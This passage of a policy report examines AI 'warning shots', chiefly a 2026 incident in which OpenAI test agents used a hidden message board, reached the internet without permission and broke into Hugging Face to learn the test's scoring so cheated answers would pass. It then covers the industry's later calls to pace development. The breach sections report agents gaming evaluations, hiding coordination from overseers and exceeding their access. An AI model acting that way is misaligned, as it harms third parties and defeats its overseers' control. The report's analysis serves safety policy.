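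That conclusion suits people who already wanted a halt. By their high standard, an incident that only led companies to supervise their models properly would count as a failure. The conditions may not all be necessary, either. The ozone hole was visceral and unexpected, but scientists still disagreed about its cause when DuPont endorsed a worldwide limit on CFCs.

### What would change a skeptic's mind

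People who doubt that warning shots would work often quote a forecasting study in which skeptics said that a serious AI incident would raise their estimate of the risk only from 0.10% to 0.25%. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, brought together 22 people for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Eleven were skeptics, including nine "superforecasters," who have an excellent record of predicting events. The other 11 were AI safety researchers and other well-informed people who were worried about AI. The participants read background material, debated online and on video calls, and looked for events that would change their minds if they happened before 2030.

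They estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median skeptic began at 0.10% and ended at 0.12%. The median worried participant went from 25% to 20%. They also gave the estimate they would hold if a particular event happened. Here are the median answers to some of these questions, with the estimate if the event did not happen in parentheses:

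| Event before 2030 | Skeptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| A "warning shot" | 0.25% (0.10%) | 32% (22%) |
| Two events in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people, after about 10 minutes' thought | 0.32% (0.10%) | 37% (23%) |
| The same two events, after about an hour's thought | 1.30% (0.10%) | 17% (23%) |
| Testers find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 1.00% (0.10%) | 25% (23%) |

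The famous figure is therefore the smallest of the skeptics' four responses. When the skeptics spent an hour on the more severe scenario, their median estimate rose 13-fold. The worried group's answer to the same question changed direction with more thought, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that this raises doubts about the robustness of all the forecasts.

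The study also measured only beliefs about the risk and did not measure willingness to act on it. If a catastrophe would kill eight billion people, a 0.10% chance of it is an expected loss of eight million lives. Under the threshold rule, that justifies considerable precaution even without a warning shot. One participant wrote that a 1% chance of AI killing most people and a 25% chance were both "too damn high," and so should lead to the same policy.

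Two other results bear on how people might respond to a real incident. The most informative event for the skeptics was superforecasters as a group changing their views, so the skeptics might wait for each other, as the students in the smoke-filled room did. Three of the worried participants lowered their estimates during the study because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after a product launch (GPT-4) rather than a disaster.

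### The breach

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said it had reduced the safeguards that normally make its models refuse such work. The test used GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The research model did most of the damage. Many copies of the models worked as agents, taking actions on their own to complete a task. OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet and separate from each other.

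OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the timeline. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) adds the awkward exchange of July 17.

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent left the first note for other agents on a shared system. |
| Late May | An OpenAI team noticed an agent using this improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. |
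| July 4–5 | The agents' activity caused an outage. The leaders of the response did not know about the message board, though their repairs happened to erase it. |
| July 8 | OpenAI had restarted its tests, and the agents rebuilt the message board. |
| July 10–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it. |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. |
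| July 19–20 | A security alert led OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible. |
| July 21 | OpenAI announced this publicly. |

The known harm was small. Hugging Face said it had found no sign of tampering with its public models, but that the intruder had obtained several credentials and a limited set of internal data (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*). As part of the attack, the agents also got into four accounts on other companies' services. OpenAI said its own customers' data was unaffected.

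On August 26, OpenAI published a full report. The same day, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published their own investigation. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages and about 700 had joined the attack.

They also corrected the early accounts of why the breach happened. OpenAI had first said that the models were trying to get the test answers. But *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had developed a way to cheat on any of the tasks. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that the scoring system would accept answers they got by cheating. According to OpenAI, its own version of the scoring did not check how agents found their answers, so the attack could not have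 improved their scores.

The hardest tasks seem to have driven much of this. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible.

METR and Redwood examined only July 7–13, the period OpenAI asked them to study. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of why the team that saw the first signs in late May did not alert the people who could have stopped the tests. Forlini adds that OpenAI has not published the instructions it gave the agents.

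### Rogue, or badly supervised?

Some experts questioned whether the models had gone rogue. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, told Stokel-Walker that the agent "was asked to do something, and it did it," though by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests AI for deception, thought "rogue" was fair if it meant behavior far outside what OpenAI intended, but not if it meant the model had malicious goals of its own.

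The August findings favor Hobbhahn's description because some agents did more than follow instructions. They wrote in their reasoning that attacking another company was probably unauthorized, and then carried on. Others refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical."

But the people who blamed OpenAI also had a strong case. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI*, reports the argument of Cris Thomas, a security specialist, that humans had designed the experiment, lowered the guardrails and kept it running. OpenAI's own tests support him. When OpenAI added the instructions and software from its public products, the models' tendency to attack computer systems fell more than 100-fold. OpenAI also already had a system for monitoring its models' reasoning but had not used it in the experiment. It estimates that the system's current version would have alerted its security team more than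 a day before the breach.

Whether people see the breach as a warning depends largely on which of these explanations they accept. Consider someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that companies will be unable to control their most capable models. If they think a breach like this is five times as likely if that is true, their estimate should rise to 36%. If they think careless supervision would have led to the same breach either way, it should stay at 10%. For someone who starts at 90%, the same fivefold difference raises the estimate only to 98%, so the people who best understand a danger may learn the least from a warning shot.

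Insiders seem to have been less surprised than the public. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes an anonymous OpenAI employee as saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while." The day before OpenAI admitted responsibility for the breach, it revealed that it had shut down another internal model that got out of its test environment. In April, Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorized access, which the company discovered when the model emailed a researcher. According to The Decoder, METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. Each time, the companies could fix the particular flaw and carry on, which is how the normalization of deviance began at NASA.

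Another reason for doubt was that the story might flatter OpenAI by showing how capable its models were. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher and hacker, called the announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second." OpenAI may well have written it with publicity in mind, but the main facts do not depend on OpenAI's word, because Hugging Face had detected the attack independently and the outside investigators read about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work.

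### What OpenAI did

OpenAI shut down the research model and restricted access to it. It also paused reinforcement learning, a type of training, on its latest models intended for release. In late August, some work was resuming under stricter controls, but the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI said the measures had come at significant cost, and that it would slow the development of new abilities when its safeguards needed time to catch up.

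OpenAI now requires monitoring of the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when it uses software tools in this kind of training or in tests. It also wrote clearer rules about when staff must report a concern, who must respond and who can stop a test. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, whereas Thiokol's engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe the night before Challenger's launch.

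This response is more specific than most of those made before the disasters in this report. But OpenAI wrote the rules itself and can change them. A rule that stops expensive work will also be hardest to follow after a run of false alarms. The company had seen the danger in late May but acted decisively only after another company had been attacked.

Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" and $100 million worth of computing power to build defenses against such attacks, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Fortune (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, avoided journalists' questions two days after the announcement, saying that the company was still investigating. The August report answered many of those questions.

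### An incident too small to report

OpenAI did not have to tell the public about the breach. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI companies to disclose critical safety incidents, but according to Booth, only those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy property worth more than $1 billion. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal think tank, told Booth that with such a high bar, "only the most grievous incidents will actually be reported."

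Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said the version the legislature first passed would have covered the breach. He blamed lobbying by OpenAI and others for the higher threshold in the final law. He was glad OpenAI had disclosed the breach, but thought disclosure should have been mandatory.

A threshold based on the size of the harm is a poor way to collect warnings. A warning shot is useful because it reveals a danger before it does great harm, so a law that covers only near-catastrophes will miss most warning shots. The damage at Hugging Face was tiny compared with $1 billion, but the breach showed that hundreds of agents could cooperate for days without their developer noticing. Lawmakers could instead require a report whenever a model gets out of its test environment or enters someone else's computers without permission, even if it does no damage. Companies would file many reports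 of trivial incidents, and a regulator would need enough staff to find the important ones.

OpenAI's decision to come forward is weak evidence that companies will disclose such incidents voluntarily. By then, Hugging Face had published its own account and reported the attack to the police, so OpenAI risked being found out if it kept quiet. OpenAI also did not tell the public what its staff had seen in late May until after the breach.

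### How the breach scores

Judged against the researchers' conditions, the breach did well on some and badly on others:

| Condition | Met? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Yes | It happened. |
| Timely | Probably | OpenAI could still shut the model down, but it expects other companies' models to become as capable soon. |
| Visceral | Hardly | The victims were a company's computers, and the harm is difficult to picture. |
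| Sudden | Yes, for the public | The news broke within a week, though the signs inside OpenAI had built up since May. |
| Unexpected | Partly | It surprised the public more than it surprised insiders. |
| Attributed to AI | Yes | OpenAI admitted it and had records of the agents' reasoning, though some experts put the blame on people. |
| Backlash | Mixed | Some people wanted tighter controls, and others wanted more AI for defense. |
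| Policy ready | Partly | Better monitoring was available at once, and New York had already drafted a stricter disclosure rule. |

These ratings are a matter of judgment, especially for backlash, since AI company staff, their chief executives and governments were also arguing in 2026 about whether to slow AI development. The breach was a stronger warning than the imagined AI pandemic on that scenario's weakest point, because nobody had to guess whether AI was involved. It was weakest on visceral impact because nobody got hurt. Hobbhahn thought OpenAI was lucky that its models had attacked another AI company and not ordinary people.

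The mixed score on backlash may matter more. OpenAI's first statement recommended stronger safeguards, but it also encouraged defenders to apply for access to its most capable models, which OpenAI gave to Hugging Face. Delangue similarly asked for computing power. This response is sensible for a company under attack, but it means that even an incident everyone attributes to AI can increase demand for it. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argued the following week that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the breach implied.

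## The 2026 call to slow AI development, and what followed

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, which train the most capable AI models, published a joint statement. They wanted the world to be able to pace that work, meaning to slow it deliberately so that safeguards can keep up. By the end of November, the heads of the leading companies had endorsed pacing, and Anthropic had put off training its next model for at least six weeks.

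### What the employees asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) said that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. It asked the US government to support international work on the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

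The AI workers wanted the option of a pause, with a neutral party to check that every company kept to it. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they were not asking anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told her that "they don't want a pause."

The AI employees cited competitive pressure, writing that no company or country could easily slow down alone. This is the same problem as in the two-bank example. Charles Prince made much the same point to regulators in 2007, but he did so at a private dinner, while the AI employees made it in public alongside their rivals.

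OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the call's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the call within a day. Anthropic had already called for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause in June, when it disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code.

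The statement was a vague warning that gave no date or probability, perhaps because more than a thousand people from rival companies had to agree on every word. Some signatories were blunter in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow down if they want to survive. He feared an "intelligence explosion," in which AI keeps getting better at creating better AI, and compared it to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

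### A resignation and an essay

On September 7, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly." He thought that OpenAI's staff had not understood what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were racing to be first because they trusted nobody else to be.

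Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but this time two people who still worked at Anthropic publicly backed much of what the departing researcher said, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He also said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means getting it to do what its developers intend. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

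Coxon's warning was news within two days, whereas the public learned of Harry Markopolos's and Richard Bowen's warnings only after the losses they had warned of. Coxon's was also harder to check. Markopolos had market data and Bowen had loan files, but a 10% chance of extinction is a personal judgment about something that has never happened. Hubinger's figure is not unusual, though. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when the question was about losing control of AI.

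Other resignations followed. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left and called its culture "broken," according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

On September 12, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for changing his mind about the speed of AI development. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build the next generation of AI. He thought this had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second was the Hugging Face breach. He feared that a more capable but no better aligned group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet in six to 12 months and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

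He had thought the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could not have used the time well. The models of the day were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own for long, so there was little of that behavior to study. Current models misbehave in ways worth studying, and he argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

He proposed three steps:

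1. Each company gives outside evaluators permanent access, much like that of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from their governments where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, chiefly China.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first. Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress."

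Three other AI leaders endorsed Amodei's call within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Amodei published at 10 a.m., and an hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI competes with Anthropic, wrote that "Dario is right." Musk had signed an open letter in 2023 asking for a pause, but he had not joined the industry's recent calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct but the details needed work. Altman promised the most of the three, saying OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access, according to White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*.

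### How governments replied

President Trump rejected the idea. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI, wins." TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reported that he blamed "very negative forces" for the growing opposition to AI.

David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know the whole thing was "just another bid for regulatory capture," meaning an attempt to get rules written in the companies' favor. The dare was a fair test of a single company's sincerity, but a less fair test of whether the companies could slow down together, since rivals who agree to hold back products risk breaking antitrust law. Prince had raised the same problem.

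China's foreign ministry accused the American companies of "fearmongering." But the same week, according to White, the head of China's Ministry of State Security described AI as a potential threat to the Communist Party. Later in September, during a state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, as Amodei mentions in a footnote to his second essay. A hotline does not slow AI development, but it is more cooperation than the public insults would suggest.

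China matters to the plan because, as Amodei says, Chinese companies will overtake American ones if the American companies slow down by more than their lead. In September he said that an extra year or two was needed to reduce the danger greatly, but in November he put the lead at rarely more than six to 12 months. An American slowdown alone could therefore provide the extra year only if the lead is at its longest. The rest of the time has to come from an agreement with China or from slowing China down, and Amodei supports export controls to slow it down.

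Congress was mostly alarmed, but its members were about to go home. Members begged House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep Congress in session to act on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders was already pushing for a mandatory pause and a ban on the most advanced systems.

On September 29, Trump brought the industry's leaders to the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that they agreed to four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called the accord "morally binding." *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that it is voluntary, and *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala)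 adds that it creates no legally binding rules. Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, and Amodei called the accord "a start."

The government had used binding powers before the employees wrote their statement. In June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing undefined national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Anthropic suspended both models entirely for several weeks. Officials then made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers. These orders show that Washington can stop a frontier company within days. But they restricted who could use finished models, so the companies were still free to train the next ones.

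In November, Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, starting in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. According to the article, strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though any bill would still need Trump's signature.

### What the companies delayed

Several pauses and delays did happen in 2026, and they had different causes:

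| When | What waited | For how long | Who decided, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Several weeks | The Commerce Department, over national security |
| Early summer | Full release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Released in stages | Federal officials, over what the model could do |
| July and August | Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models | Weeks, with the largest run still on hold in late August | OpenAI, after the breach |
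| August | Some work on OpenAI's Astra, and its wider release | About a month | OpenAI, over Astra's hacking ability |
| November to January | Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic, to improve security and alignment |

The Astra delay comes closest to a case of a company following a rule it had set in advance. In a written policy, OpenAI defines a "critical" level of danger and pledges to pause development at that level until it has better controls. On August 8, The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reported that the company had paused some of its work on Astra. Ten days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the critical level for hacking as one reason for strengthening the company's safeguards.

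By September 8, however, Astra was on sale. It was so popular that OpenAI ran short of computing power and stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. OpenAI had also told reporters that on August 28 it began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. On August 26, it had said its largest reinforcement learning run was on hold. Both statements can be true if the new model was at an earlier stage of training. Still, a company that decides for itself when a danger is critical and when its controls are good enough can follow its own rule and be delayed by only a month.

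Anthropic had also paused some training while it investigated incidents of its own. On November 30, Amodei (2026) disclosed a longer delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the sequel to his essay. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed a higher standard of alignment and security than it could yet meet. It therefore moved the start of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces the passage, in which Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company would wait longer if necessary.

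Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is probably true for Anthropic, but for the world six weeks is only about a ninth of the one year he gave as the minimum useful slowdown. The actual delay could be shorter, because a leader slowing down alone can delay the frontier by no more than its own lead. If Anthropic's next model would have come out two months before any rival's, a six-week delay means the world gets AI of that strength six weeks later. If Anthropic was only two weeks ahead, a rival gets there first and the world gets it two weeks later. If Anthropic was behind, there is no delay. Because of this limit, the employees asked for something that would bind everyone.

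Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei presents this as a first step toward a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company that trained three such models a year would wait six weeks in all, but it could keep using its older models for the research during that time. The essay also says Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from making its models more capable to alignment and safety, which RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, thought was costly too.

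The companies still released products and raised money. On September 29, the day of the accord, OpenAI launched several products meant to make AI more independent. It was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. It had postponed its stock market debut, which Altman said could wait until the company could "make confident safety decisions." Anthropic went ahead with its own debut in November and released two new models that month, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2.

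### Letting outsiders in

Outside evaluators gained more than anyone else from the calls. In October, Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, one of the groups that had investigated the Hugging Face breach, access similar to what its own employees have. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), these groups will publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

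This could fix a weakness in the investigation of the breach, when METR and Redwood Research saw only the week that OpenAI asked them to study. Outsiders who work inside a company every day have a better chance of noticing something like the agents' message board in May before it leads to an attack. They can also confirm that a training run has not started, which makes the company's promises about pacing easier to believe.

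Anthropic compared its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Those examiners are an imperfect safeguard, since federal supervisors were responsible for Citigroup's main bank in 2007. METR also lacks a bank examiner's legal authority and works at Anthropic only because the company agreed to it. AI companies can also choose their examiners. White reports that Anthropic decided not to submit its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, to the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, at about the time Amodei was promising METR permanent access.

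### Did the calls serve the companies?

Others besides Sacks suspected a motive. John Strand, who owns a security firm, told TechRadar that he had been leaning toward seeing calls for a slowdown as "purely performative." Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. The election was 51 days away, and legislators had just realized that cracking down on AI could win votes.

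The companies' finances fit this suspicion but do not prove it. In the same leaked prospectus, Anthropic told investors how it might become worth more than $2 trillion and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." This is weak evidence of either honesty or cynicism, because a company selling shares has legal reasons to list every risk it can think of.

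The companies' requests are more informative than their tone. A company that wanted a mild federal law to shield it would ask Congress to stop the states from passing stricter ones and to protect companies that obey the law from lawsuits. Amodei opposed both in his second essay, writing that federal rules should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that compliance should not excuse a company from liability for harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed on both points, although he considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" and complains that the company is racing to superintelligence while setting them.

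On the same day, in *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI president Greg Brockman supported limits "on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people." They also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Altman had separately said that pacing does not mean stopping innovation, according to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. A limit that applies only to future systems requires OpenAI to give up nothing today, so it is weaker evidence of the company's motives than its postponed stock market debut.

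The proposals could serve a company's interests and still be good. DuPont backed worldwide limits on CFCs partly because it expected to profit from substitutes, and the limits worked. Anthropic would likewise gain from a law requiring evaluators at every company, since it already has them. The danger is that companies will support only the rules that suit them. Amodei's five principles for a law include risk assessments, testing and evaluators, which Anthropic has largely adopted. They also include a speed limit and pacing, which would require a much greater sacrifice. A bill could lose these last two and still have the companies' support, so it is important to watch whether they survive.

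### How fast was the response?

By one measure, no warning about a technology has produced a faster reaction. The heads of four rival companies endorsed the employees' statement within 46 days, and the accord came 63 days after the statement. Governments took 13 years after the first warning about CFCs to agree on the Montreal Protocol. Johnson Wax gave up CFC sprays within about a year, but it had cheap substitutes, whereas a frontier company that delays its main product risks falling behind its competitors. Outsiders are also now working inside two of the frontier companies, which few people would have predicted at the start of the year.

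The comparison, however, makes the response on AI look faster than it was by counting only from July 2026. Campaigners had asked for a pause in 2023, and Axios notes that warnings about AI safety had circulated for a decade. It also compares a treaty that governments could enforce with a one-page promise that they cannot. A fast response doesn't prove much in any case. In 1976, President Ford announced a national vaccination program two weeks after the CDC's advisers met.

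Almost everything that happened between July and December was a statement, a proposal or a voluntary step that the company could reverse. According to Lotz, the states still led on regulation at the end of November. The only orders that had forced a frontier company to stop anything came before the calls and were not about the pace of development. The largest concession was Anthropic's six-week delay. "Much talk and little constraint" is therefore the better description so far, although that may change. The delay is due to end in January 2027, when the new Congress takes its seats.

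## Which causes of failure AI warnings are most exposed to

Any of the seven causes of failure could stop a correct warning about AI from prompting action, but some are more likely to than others. A high grade means that the cause already shapes how companies or governments respond and that little counteracts it. A moderate grade means there is substantial evidence on both sides, and a low grade means the cause mostly doesn't affect AI warnings. The grades are judgments about how easily a warning could fail, not about whether it is right.

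### Cost before harm: high

A long AI slowdown would be expensive from the start. Roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to hopes for AI, according to Axios, so anyone with a pension could lose money. Benjamin Todd, a writer who tracks AI forecasts, put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026 (*AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Even if a slowdown succeeded, nobody could identify the people it had saved, as with a flood warning system.

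Companies do take smaller precautions that use computing power or slow product work, but none has yet accepted anything like a year's delay. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run them. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

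Delay could also lead to deaths. Suppose that waiting a year means a million people die of diseases that AI would have helped to cure. If waiting lowers the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points, it saves eight million of the eight billion people alive, on average, and is worth it. If it lowers the chance by only 0.01 points, it saves 800,000, which is fewer than the million who die, and is not worth it. Nobody can measure which figure is closer to the truth, so officials have to weigh a large and certain loss of life against a benefit supported only by argument.

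### Credibility: moderate

Unlike Harry Markopolos, some of the people warning about AI are among the most famous scientists in their field, and many of their colleagues share the worry to some degree. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. One question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that 37.8% to 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

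The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high numbers. Prominent researchers disagree even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the danger of 99.9% from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, and 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest prize with Hinton, has said the danger is lower than that of an asteroid strike. An official who would rather do nothing can therefore find a distinguished scientist whose view supports that choice.

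Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main association of AI researchers, declined to take part in the survey because he thought many of the questions took the viewpoint of people who expect doom. About 20,000 people received an invitation, and only one in seven answered. The survey's leader replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the survey is. Even a perfect survey would measure only opinion, though, and AI researchers are not necessarily experts on how societies collapse.

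Asking the models doesn't settle the matter either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the same question. The median answer was 10%, and nine-tenths of the estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. These estimates vary much less than people's do, but the models learned from much of the same text, which probably included the surveys.

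The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer the most developed alternative to these fears. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity, which took decades to change factories because owners had to reorganize the work around it. They expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, leaving time to adapt. They prefer policies that make society more resilient rather than drastic limits on AI. Elsewhere they argue that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy, because there is no record of similar events to calculate from.

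They are right that the estimates have weak foundations. Their point about slow adoption is less reassuring, because some dangerous uses of AI don't depend on anyone else adopting it. For example, the models that broke into Hugging Face in July were still inside OpenAI. A defender of the normal view can answer that ordinary security would have stopped them. Artem Dinaburg, a security researcher, takes a similar position in Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, though he admits that alignment looks much harder than his own work.

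The accusation that AI companies issue warnings to shape regulation in their favor also makes the companies less credible. That accusation fits poorly with a report, repeated in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), that some of Anthropic's investors wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to tone down his warnings. Investors would have little reason to complain if the warnings were obviously good for business.

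The grade is moderate because people believe some AI warnings much more readily than others. Few governments now doubt that AI can help hackers. They can more reasonably doubt that it could end humanity, and the case for the most burdensome precautions depends mostly on that claim.

### Responsibility: moderate

Several public bodies have some power over AI models:

| Body | What it can do | Main limit |
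|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | Cut off foreign users, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026 | It relied on national security and left training alone. |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Act against unfair or deceptive practices; in 2021 it made a photo app delete its algorithms | It usually acts after a company has misled people. |
| California | Fine companies that break its AI disclosure law | It cannot block a model under that law. |
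| European Commission | Restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model under the EU AI Act, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue | Its power concerns models on the EU market and may not reach one used only inside a company. |
| UK AI Security Institute | Test models and publish what it finds | It has no power to stop a release, and companies can decline to take part. |
| United Nations | Collect scientific advice and host talks | It has no authority over AI companies. |

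The European power is the broadest, but the Commission could not use it until August 2026. In the United States, the federal review of new models is voluntary, and the government has not published the details, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a law letting the government block a model's release after outside testing. Forkast reported in August that a proposed Kill Switch Act was still before Congress. No body in the table is responsible for deciding whether a company should begin training a more dangerous model.

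When companies split work between them, as organizations did at Grenfell, a risk can also become no one's responsibility. In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, its Claude models got into real computer systems during hacking tests. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but the outside firm that built the tests had left the connection open. Anthropic had been strengthening its own security since April, but later admitted that it had overlooked tests in this work, and "third-party evaluations above all."

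But a frontier model has one developer, so someone with a warning knows whom to contact, which was not true of the cladding on a tower. The US government can also act quickly, as it did in June.

### Competition: high

The leading companies' own policies reflect this competitive pressure. In 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, and it repeated that commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). In February 2026, it dropped the promise to pause. An executive said it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead," Semafor reported.

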